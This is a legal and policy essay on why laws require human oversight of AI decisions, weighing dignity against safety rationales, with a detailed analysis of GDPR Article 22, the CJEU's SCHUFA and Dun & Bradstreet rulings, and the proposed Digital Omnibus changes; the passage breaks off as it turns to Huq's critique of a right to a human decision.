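# Dignity and safety as reasons for legally required human oversight of AI

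## Two reasons to require a human, and how to tell them apart

Human oversight of AI means that people take part in, watch over or review what an AI system does. Lawmakers increasingly require it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a qualified right not to face important decisions made by a machine alone, and the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty such policies in the United States. The term "oversight mandate" covers all these rules, whether the human acts before, during or after the machine.

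Lawmakers have two main reasons for requiring human oversight of AI, dignity and safety, and a refused loan shows the difference. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications and turns a woman down because her score is just below the cut-off. Her income dropped for six months while she cared for a sick parent, but the model's inputs included only the drop, not the reason for it. She wants to explain this to a person who can understand it and answer her, and she may want that even if the answer is still no. A financial regulator looking at the same refusal wants to know how many refusals like it are wrong, whether they cluster in one group of customers, and whether anyone at the bank can switch the model off if it is faulty. If all the refusals were correct, the regulator would have no reason to object that nobody had spoken to her.

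The applicant's complaint rests on the dignitary rationale, which holds that the law should require a human because the affected person has a claim to human judgment, whatever its effect on accuracy. The affected person is the individual whom the decision is about or who bears its effects. The regulator's concern rests on the safety rationale, which holds that the law should require a human because humans can catch errors and stop harm that the system would otherwise cause. "Safety" here includes preventing a wrongly refused mortgage as well as a plane crash.

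Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, observed that human oversight in data-protection law typically relates to human dignity, whereas in the draft AI Act it related to minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also read risk mitigation as a key objective of oversight under the Act. The underlying disagreement, over whether procedures matter in themselves, is older than AI. Reeves (2025), in *Agents of Our Interests*, describes a currently popular view in legal philosophy that procedural rights are mere instruments, with no inherent value to the people who hold them. Someone who holds this view about trials will probably also hold it about a right to have a human decide a loan application.

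Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives trust as another reason for oversight. People are more likely to use a technology they trust, and the European Commission wanted them to use AI. But Laux also points out that trust in an ineffective overseer is misplaced and possibly harmful. Trust alone is therefore a weak reason for a mandate, because it is worth having only if the overseer is already useful.

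The institution behind a document is a poor guide to its reasons for requiring human oversight. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, and "effective" oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Both definitions depend on results, although one might expect a data-protection authority to reason from dignity. A loan officer who listened carefully to the applicant and changed nothing would struggle to meet either one. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues on grounds of dignity against leaving credit approval entirely to automated systems, but it also soon turns to redress for errors.

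### Nine roles for a human

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a human into an automated process rarely say what they want that human to do. They describe nine illustrative roles and note that one person often fills several at once. The right-hand column below, which sorts the roles by rationale, is not part of their scheme.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Rationale |
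|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt results to unusual circumstances, counteract bias | Safety |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it malfunctions | Safety |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Both |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the affected person | Dignitary |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Both, or neither |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Neither |
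| Friction | Slow the system down | Sometimes safety |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Neither |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Usually neither |

The corrective and resilience roles make up the safety rationale. The simplest kind of correction is catching a factual mistake. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. When a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud accusations were still wrong, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Correction can also mean fitting a sound general recommendation to a particular person. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, while a doctor may know that the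 patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will not accept one. Lawmakers may also want a human to counteract bias, for instance by checking a facial-recognition match, because researchers have found such software less accurate for Black women than for white men.

Resilience concerns the breakdown of the system rather than a single bad output. The standard example is a pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends a plane into a dive. The equivalent at a bank is an employee with the authority to take the scoring model offline. Both roles are justified by their results, so an overseer who catches no problems and couldn't stop any adds no safety, however conscientious they are.

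### Strong and weak forms of the dignitary argument

The dignitary role is harder to define, and Crootof and colleagues distinguish two arguments for it. In the strong form, human judgment is respectful in itself. Letting a machine settle something important about a person treats that person as an object, or as what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave called a "data shadow", the image of someone created by registered data. A human decision-maker reduces the risk of this wrong simply by being human. In the weak form, the human matters because they consider the affected person's individual context, let the person speak and give them a way to contest the result.

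Kaminski (2019) had earlier separated several concerns about dignity in *Binary Governance*. Some critics, mostly European, say that a machine's decision about a person inherently treats that person as an object. Others complain that sorting people by statistical correlation fails to treat them as individuals, or that profiling narrows the choices open to them. Only the first objection requires the decision-maker to be human. A loan officer who judged an applicant by her postcode, for example, would fail to treat her as an individual just as software would.

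Under the strong form, the bank must have a human make the decision, even if a model has a perfect record. Under the weak form, the applicant needs someone who will listen and can act on what they hear, so this form would no longer justify requiring a human if software could one day do this equally well. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky criticized the strong form as "neo-Luddite", and philosophers still dispute whether anyone has a right to a human decision.

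The problem with the weak form is instead that it overlaps with the safety rationale. A loan officer who learns about the sick parent and reverses the refusal has both respected the applicant and corrected an error. The two rationales differ when the officer hears her out but upholds the refusal. On the weak dignitary view, she has still received something she had a claim to, while on the safety view, the bank has used staff time to review a decision that was already correct.

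### Reasons and blame

Two of the nine roles can serve both dignity and safety. One of them, giving reasons, serves dignity if an applicant has a claim to know why the bank refused her, and safety if knowing why helps her expose a mistake. Kaminski treats justification as a separate concern from dignity and from an "instrumental" concern with error and bias, but argues that, like dignity, it can be fully addressed only by individual rights.

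The reasons a human gives for a decision can also be a sham. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it, although the origin of the data mattered far more. A human could therefore make a decision look more legitimate while giving the applicant an explanation invented after the fact, without knowing why the model scored her as it did. This would not make the decision more accurate, and it is hard to describe as respectful.

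Accountability can also serve either dignity or safety. A named official who must answer to the applicant gives her someone to address as an equal, which serves her dignity. The official may also take more care because a mistake could bring a penalty, which serves safety. Crootof and colleagues accept that responsibility can fairly fall on a human who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A human without those is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for events beyond their control. American road-safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of a car less than one second before impact. A driver handed control that late cannot prevent the crash, so the handover does not protect the people the car hits.

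The other roles matter here mainly because they can be mistaken for better reasons to require a human. Friction may serve safety, for example if a regulator required human approval of each trade to slow high-frequency trading. But the warm-body role protects the worker rather than the affected person, and Crootof and colleagues note that professionals often defend their jobs by saying that they correct errors. A human in the stand-in role only makes it look as if something has been done, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill this role.

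### A gate and a switch

Roles describe purposes, but a statute also has to give the human a position in the process. The usual vocabulary for this goes back to the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) distinguished robots that deliver force only on a human command ("in the loop"), robots that act under an operator who can override them ("on the loop"), and robots that act without any human input ("out of the loop"). *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes much the same usage today. Other writers use the words more loosely. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including people whom others would place on the loop and people with no real power to affect the result. They chose this broad definition because they wanted to study laws that place humans badly.

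In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by causal role rather than spatial position. A human in the loop is "constitutive" because the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is "corrective" because the process produces decisions by default, and the human stands outside it and can prevent, change or override them. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

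On a well-known scale of automation, the line falls between levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object before going ahead. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority. Baum and Laux see it as a difference in kind, because if the human doesn't respond, the decision is blocked at level five but goes through at level six. The bank's officer is a gate if refusals take effect only once the officer signs them, however routine the signature, and a switch if the software sends refusals out while the officer watches and can pull one back.

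Humans can oversee an AI system at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who can intervene before a given output takes effect from one who reviews logs later and adjusts how the system behaves in future. A third kind of overseer sets limits in advance, such as a ceiling on the loans that software may refuse on its own, and revises them with experience.

They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. On this definition, oversight is always corrective, so a clerk who must click "approve" on every file without exercising judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer. This is narrower than the usage Laux had adopted three years earlier, when "first-degree" overseers included doctors and judges whose own judgment formed part of the initial decision. The newer definition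 also makes the safety rationale part of what "oversight" means. It therefore fits Article 14 of the AI Act, which refers to effective oversight, better than Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

The causal distinction tends to match the two rationales. If every applicant has a claim to human judgment, every decision needs a human contribution, so a legislature that accepts the claim will require a gate. If the aim is to limit errors, a switch is enough, because nobody has to review every file as long as someone can spot bad decisions and stop them.

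But gates can serve safety. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the draft AI Act of 2021 required providers to design biometric identification systems so that two people could sign off on any match. A suspect's dignity might call for one human judgment, but a second signature serves mainly to check the first. Switches can also serve dignity. When an applicant can demand human review of an automatic refusal, the machine decides by default and the human corrects from outside, but the purpose may be to give the applicant a hearing. Such appeals don't fit easily into the newer taxonomy, because the reviewer steps in after the refusal has taken effect but aims to change that refusal rather than the system's future behaviour. They fit better in the earlier version in Laux, where "second-degree" overseers correct or reverse a decision after it is made.

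One person may also hold both positions. The officer who signs each refusal may be the only employee in a position to notice that the model has started to make errors. Baum and Laux regard this as workable but risky, because working with the system every day makes the officer familiar with it but reduces critical distance and makes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, more likely. Their main remedy is a separate overseer at a higher level who looks at patterns across many decisions.

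### Six questions to put to a law

The details of a law's design are better evidence of which rationale it serves than the label on the duty or the position of the human, neither of which settles the matter. Six questions help to identify those details. For most laws, the answers will not all support the same rationale.

1. Who can invoke the duty? If the affected person has a claim to human judgment, she must be able to assert it herself. Kaminski concludes that only individual rights can fully meet dignitary concerns, while concerns about error and bias often lead to audits, technical requirements and oversight boards. A duty that only a regulator can enforce may protect the applicant well, but it gives her no claim to be heard.

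2. What triggers it? A dignitary duty should depend on how much the decision matters to the person and on whether a human has already made it. A safety duty should depend on the likelihood and gravity of harm. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) takes the latter approach and recommends oversight proportionate to risk. Some systems raise only one of the two concerns: as Crootof and colleagues remark, an incoming missile has no dignitary claim to a human targeting decision, though the people operating the air-defence system may badly want an override.

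3. When does the human act? The strong dignitary form places the human at the moment of decision. The weak form can accept a later hearing if it comes soon enough to make a difference. For safety, the best moment is usually before harm occurs, and the EDPS accordingly treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind. Periodic review also has safety value, because it can protect future applicants even when it comes too late for this one.

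4. What must the human be able to do? Crootof and colleagues observe that a human who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, whereas one who gives reasons needs insight into the decision but not the power to alter it. The weak dignitary form needs someone who can listen, understand and reopen the individual file. Safety may require much more. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, meaning that an operator can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal, and it lists appeals for affected individuals as a separate item. An officer who can reopen one file cannot protect the next thousand applicants from the same fault.

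5. Can the affected person waive it? People can ordinarily give up a claim that exists for their own sake, and an applicant in a hurry might prefer an instant automated answer. (Those who regard dignity as inalienable would object, so a ban on waiver does not rule out a dignitary purpose.) Waiver makes little sense for safety, because a faulty model endangers everyone it scores, and one customer's consent does not make it less faulty.

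6. Would the duty survive proof that the machine is more accurate than the reviewer? This question separates the rationales most sharply. Crootof and colleagues argue that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do, dignity and the need for justification might still favour a central role for a human in sentencing. The European Parliament's amendments to the draft AI Act leaned the other way: as Laux reports, one provided that overseers should not interfere where doing so would increase risks or worsen performance.

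The sixth question needs care because a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve the combined result. Suppose the model gets 50 of every 1,000 loan decisions wrong and a reviewer catches half of those. The reviewer improves the result if they wrongly overturn fewer than 25 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2.6 percent, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the model improves until only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who still catches half must wrongly overturn fewer than five of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.5 percent. The corrective case for review therefore weakens as the model gets better, but average accuracy does not settle whether the bank still needs someone who can shut the model down if it fails badly. The strong dignitary case does not depend on any of these figures.

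## The GDPR's right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR is the main European rule on decisions machines make about people without human help. It gives everyone "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The idea came from a 1978 French law, by way of Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives as examples online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is much like the case of the woman whose bank refused her a loan.

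### What the article requires

Paragraph 1 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. For example, it applies when a bank lets a model refuse loans by itself.

Paragraph 2 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data), if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, repeat another scholar's comparison of the article to a Swiss cheese with giant holes.

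Under paragraph 3, a controller relying on the contract or consent exception must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 prohibits basing even permitted decisions on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it.

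The article therefore gives the human one of two roles. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the human under paragraph 1 as in the loop, because a decision made without one is unlawful. Under the exceptions, they describe the human as available only on request, after the machine has decided. A bank that fits the contract or consent exception need only let customers appeal to a human, but if no exception applies, a human must take part before the decision is made.

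An applicant is not entitled to both protections at once. If she agreed to an automated decision, she can insist on speaking to someone. But if a loan officer takes a meaningful part in the refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply and she cannot use paragraph 3 to demand a hearing, even if the officer never contacted her. She may not even know that the officer exists because, as Lazcoz and de Hert point out, she has no individual right to information about that person or access to them. Paragraph 1 thus matches the strong form of the dignitary argument, that a human should judge, and paragraph 3 matches the weak form, that someone should listen.

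Lawyers long disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a right people must exercise or a prohibition that applies regardless. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data-protection authorities replaced by the European Data Protection Board in 2018, read it as a general prohibition, and most scholars agreed. The Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, took the same view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. The bank therefore breaks the law even if the applicant never objects. This matters because many applicants will not know that a machine decided.

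### Evidence for dignity and evidence for accuracy

Bygrave's phrase "data shadow" expresses the dignity-based reading of the rule, that a person has no part in a decision a machine makes from data alone. But the person would also have no part in the decision if a loan officer read only the same file. The argument therefore supports the right to state one's view at least as much as the requirement of a human judge.

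Meg Leta Jones's history of the idea, *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), argues that European lawmakers created a right to a human to protect the dignity of the people whose data were processed, while American law tended to favour full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. Lazcoz and de Hert draw on Jones when they describe the European rules as bright lines about what it means to be human. They also cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove's comparison of large databases to the authority in Kafka's *The Trial*, which arrests Joseph K. and never reasons with him. But the officials in the novel are people, so the comparison better illustrates why someone needs reasons and a hearing than why the decision-maker must be human.

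The structure of Article 22 is stronger evidence of its purpose than its history is. The duty depends on how much the decision affects the person, not on how likely it is to be wrong. A bank would not be exempt even if it proved that its model was more accurate than its loan officers. If the drafters had wanted humans mainly to catch errors, we would expect the conditions or exceptions to mention error.

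Under the second paragraph of recital 71 of the GDPR, controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct factors that lead to inaccurate data, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. These aims belong to the safety rationale, but the recital assigns them to technical and organisational measures and does not make a human reviewer responsible for them. It lists human intervention separately, together with the chance to express a point of view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

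Recitals are not binding by themselves, but the CJEU gave this one some force in the SCHUFA ruling. It held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require the recital's measures against error and discrimination, and must also provide at least for human intervention and a chance to be heard and to contest the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert had complained a year earlier that the GDPR did not specify which safeguards were "suitable" under the legal-authorisation exception, and the second requirement fills that gap.

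In the preparatory work for the 1995 Directive, Lazcoz and de Hert find two reasons for requiring a human. The first is that affected people should be able to contest decisions. The second, which they consider more important, is that organisations should remain responsible for decisions instead of handing that responsibility to a machine. This accountability can serve either dignity or safety.

### Can someone consent to a loss of dignity?

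The consent exception is hard to reconcile with the view that Article 22 protects dignity, because many constitutions treat dignity as something people cannot waive. Article 1 of both the German Basic Law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares it inviolable. Courts have sometimes enforced this against the wishes of the person concerned. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that a mayor could ban a show in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, although the man had agreed to it and earned money from it. If a machine's judgment treated people as objects in the same sense, a loan applicant's consent would not justify it.

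The GDPR's drafters knew how to write a prohibition that consent cannot lift. Article 9, on sensitive data, accepts explicit consent as an exception but lets EU or national law rule it out. The consent exception in Article 22 contains no such clause. (Article 9 does reach some automated decisions through paragraph 4 of Article 22, so a member state could in principle prevent people from consenting to automated decisions based on, say, their health records.)

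One possible reply is that declining to use a right differs from giving it up. A defendant who pleads guilty forgoes a trial on that charge but keeps the right to a trial on the next one. Consent under the GDPR is similar, since people must give it freely and can withdraw it. An applicant who wants an instant answer today has not agreed to let machines judge her permanently. Waiver is therefore compatible with some inalienable rights, but the strictest view of dignity rules out even a single waiver, just as the French ban applied to each performance.

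A better reply is that an applicant who consents to an automated decision can still demand human intervention afterwards, and nothing in paragraph 3 lets the bank ask her to give up that right in advance. Her consent waives human involvement only in the initial decision, which fits the weak form of the dignitary argument well. Under Recital 71, such decisions should also not concern children, who are poorly placed to judge what they would be waiving.

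The other two exceptions are harder to reconcile with the strong form of the dignity argument than consent is. Under the contract exception, the applicant need not agree to automation, and under the legal-authorisation exception, a legislature can impose it over her objection. If deciding about someone by machine violated inviolable dignity, neither a bank's commercial needs nor an ordinary statute should justify it. Article 22 is therefore best read as a presumption in favour of a human decision, backed by a firmer claim to human recourse.

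The consent exception therefore counts against an absolute form of the dignity rationale, but it counts more heavily against the safety rationale, because letting people waive the right makes little sense if its purpose is safety.

### Why a credit score can be a decision

The SCHUFA case tested whether an organisation could avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision in two. SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

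According to the CJEU's judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

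The CJEU answered by examining the three conditions in paragraph 1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and according to the law firm Noerr, the CJEU found the term broad enough to cover a calculated score. SCHUFA's scoring clearly met the second condition because it was profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

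The third condition, a significant effect on the person, was the difficult one, because SCHUFA did not itself refuse anybody a loan. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about lenders' behaviour, noting in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The score itself therefore significantly affected OQ. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

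This reading closed a gap that the Wiesbaden court had described. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of an automated decision from whoever makes it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A lender could also have had an employee sign each refusal, and then perhaps nobody would have been making a solely automated decision. The CJEU saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 in such three-party arrangements.

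The ruling also changed how the GDPR applies to software that only supports a human decision. In 2022, Lazcoz and de Hert wrote that paragraph 1 did not affect profiling intended as decision support for a human operator. Since SCHUFA, that is true only if the human does not rely too heavily on the profile.

SCHUFA then needed an exception. A German provision on credit scores might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision supplied a valid exception.

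The ruling places the duties of Article 22 on the company that produces the score, so OQ can call on a SCHUFA employee, who may be able to correct the score but cannot grant the loan. This makes sense for safety, because the employee is close to the source of any error. It is less satisfactory on the weak dignitary view, because OQ gets a hearing from the company that scored her but not necessarily from the lender that refused her.

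### What explanation the person is owed

Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22(3) does not. The CJEU found a basis for one in the right of access under Article 15, which covers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, that CK was not creditworthy enough. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. This answer was almost useless for objecting to the result, because CK could not tell whether her age, her address or something else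 had counted against her, or whether any of the data was wrong.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what the company ought to disclose. The expert's answer included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. So that CK could verify this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

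In the passage quoted by the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, the CJEU required the controller to give a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender might tell the applicant who cared for a sick parent that the model would have approved her loan if her income had not dropped for six months. She would then know what to raise with the reviewer.

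Her right to contest the decision depends on getting an explanation. Without one, she can tell the reviewer only that she disagrees, and the reviewer has little reason to depart from the score. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), accordingly links the explanation to the person's ability to understand and challenge the decision. A company that believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret can no longer decide for itself to withhold it. It must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

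Giving reasons can serve either dignity or safety. But CK had a right to reasons without having to show that her score was wrong, which again suggests that the right belongs to the person.

### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its scope depends on how much human involvement takes a decision outside it. The Article 29 Working Party, in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, said that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement is meaningful only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

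Each of these requirements excludes a kind of rubber-stamping. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score lacks authority. An employee who does not understand what the score measures lacks competence. Someone who sees only the score lacks the information needed to disagree with it.

Lazcoz and de Hert report that courts have accepted the regulators' standard but that it remains hard to define. They also doubt that meeting it on paper changes much. In their view, the typical problem is that a person under pressure receives a ranking of risks and has no way to question the reasoning behind it. Automation bias makes this worse.

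How often officers overrule a model can be a misleading measure of whether they review its decisions. Suppose that a model is right about 97 of every 100 applications. An officer who reads every file and never makes a mistake will agree with it 97 times, while one who accepts every result without reading the file will agree 100 times. In a small sample the two would be hard to tell apart, although only the first officer's review satisfies Article 22. The phrase "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA ruling has the same weakness, because a lender may follow a score in almost all cases out of laziness or because the score is good. Evidence of what officers read, how long they take and which decisions they reverse would be more informative.

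The guidelines also set a less demanding test than the EDPS does. An officer passes if they could have changed the decision after properly reviewing the file, even if they agree with the model. The EDPS's definition requires the officer to make decisions better, and one who always agrees with a correct model cannot show that. The older test suits a rule meant to have a human judge the case, while the newer one suits a rule meant to have a human help improve the decision.

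### An individual right or an organisational duty

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that Article 22 has failed as an individual right and that lawyers should stop treating it mainly as one. Its predecessor, Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, was in their words "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented", and by 2022 they thought the same was happening to Article 22. Courts could decide even cases about automated systems without relying on it. When campaigners challenged SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, the Hague District Court ruled against the underlying legislation in 2020 on the basis of the right to private life. The court found it unnecessary to decide whether the system fell under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

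They argue that an individual can learn little about whether human intervention works. A refused applicant sees only one decision, so she cannot tell whether the officer who reviewed it has ever changed an outcome, or whether the bank gives officers two minutes per file or twenty. Because the organisation can find out, they want to treat human intervention as part of accountability, the GDPR principle that controllers must comply with the law and be able to demonstrate that they do.

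The main instrument would be the data protection impact assessment, a documented analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing of personal data. The controller would use it to decide where a human belongs in the process, to record why, and to check, for as long as the system runs, whether the human makes a difference. Lazcoz and de Hert call this an evidence-based understanding of human intervention and argue that such intervention will not work without human governance.

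In June 2021 the Italian data-protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms it used to manage its riders, partly because the company had not provided the safeguards in Article 22(3). The case shows the appeal of the approach, since the authority could examine the whole system at once, which no single rider could have done.

The two CJEU rulings came after their paper and partly answer it. Each case started with one person's complaint and made Article 22 considerably stronger, but the cases also show how much persistence the individual route demands. OQ waited more than five years between her complaint and the ruling, and the case then had to go back to Wiesbaden. CK won in 2019 and was still trying to have that judgment enforced in 2025, and few people will litigate for that long over a phone contract.

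If an organisational duty replaced the individual right, the affected person would depend on the regulator to enforce that duty. In OQ's case, the Hesse commissioner concluded in 2020 that there was no proof of wrongdoing by SCHUFA. The case would have ended there if only the commissioner could have enforced the rules. It continued because OQ had a right of her own and could take the commissioner to court.

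The purpose of human intervention might also shift towards improving outcomes. An organisation that evaluates intervention by evidence will naturally measure whether it improves them, and may conclude that its reviewers add nothing. On the safety rationale, that would be a good reason to redesign or drop the review, but it would not answer an applicant's claim to be heard. Lazcoz and de Hert speak of turning the right into a "procedural right" within the system of accountability, and do not propose abolishing it. Their proposal is most convincing as an addition to the individual right. An impact assessment can ensure that the reviewer has enough time, information and authority, and the individual right ensures that the applicant can reach that reviewer.

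### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. That wording replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the same three cases of contract, law and consent.

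AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. The change in form makes less logical difference than this suggests, because a rule that allows something only under three conditions still forbids it in all other cases, and after SCHUFA the existing text already worked as a prohibition. But the Commission's change would have removed the word "right" from the paragraph, and with it the clearest sign that the rule exists for the affected person's sake.

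The more important change was to the contract exception. The Commission wanted it to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, if a bank claims to need an automated decision, one can object that a loan officer could make it instead. Under the proposal, that objection would have failed. Under an accompanying recital, controllers were still meant to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective options, but only among automated ones. Many important decisions about consumers concern contracts, so the presumption in favour of a human decision-maker would have lost much of its practical effect. The right to human intervention afterwards would have stayed. The proposal would therefore have removed most of Article 22's support for the strong dignitary form while keeping its support for the weak one.

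The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, did not take up the idea. The changes to Article 22 appeared to be missing from the Council's first compromise draft of February 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October. Two detailed summaries, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), cover the mandate's provisions on AI training, pseudonymised data, cookies and the reporting of data breaches, but neither mentions a change to Article 22. This is consistent with the Council having kept to its February position, though the text of the mandate would be stronger evidence.

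The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees share responsibility for the package and published a joint draft report in June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed. Members have since tabled many amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them on data protection and online privacy in *Ranking*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. Article 22 remains the law in the EU until those negotiations finish. Britain has already replaced its own version.

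### Article 22 and the six questions

| Question | Answer under Article 22 | Rationale it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke the duty? | The affected person, but the prohibition binds organisations even if nobody invokes it | Mainly dignitary |
| What triggers it? | A legal or similarly significant effect on the person, without meaningful human involvement | Dignitary |
| When does the human act? | At the moment of decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Dignitary: strong form, then weak form |
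| What must the human be able to do? | Consider all the relevant data and change the individual decision | Weak dignitary form, with some safety value |
| Can the affected person waive it? | She can waive the human decision by explicit consent, but not the later human intervention | Dignitary, though not in its absolute form |
| Would it survive proof that the machine is more accurate? | Yes, since no exception depends on accuracy | Dignitary |

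The main limit of Article 22 as a safety measure is that the reviewer need only be able to reverse one refusal. The reviewer need not be able to stop the model or reopen the refusals of people who never asked for a review, even if the case reveals a fault that affects them too.

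## The dispute over a right to a human decision

Article 22 gives people a qualified right to a human decision, but that does not show that they ought to have one. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) concludes that none of the usual justifications for such a right works. Other scholars have since extended this conclusion, and the best replies to it do not rely on human accuracy.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes about governments that use machine learning to distribute benefits and burdens, such as welfare payments or bail. His central example, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to support giving everyone in her position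 a right to have a person look into the decision.

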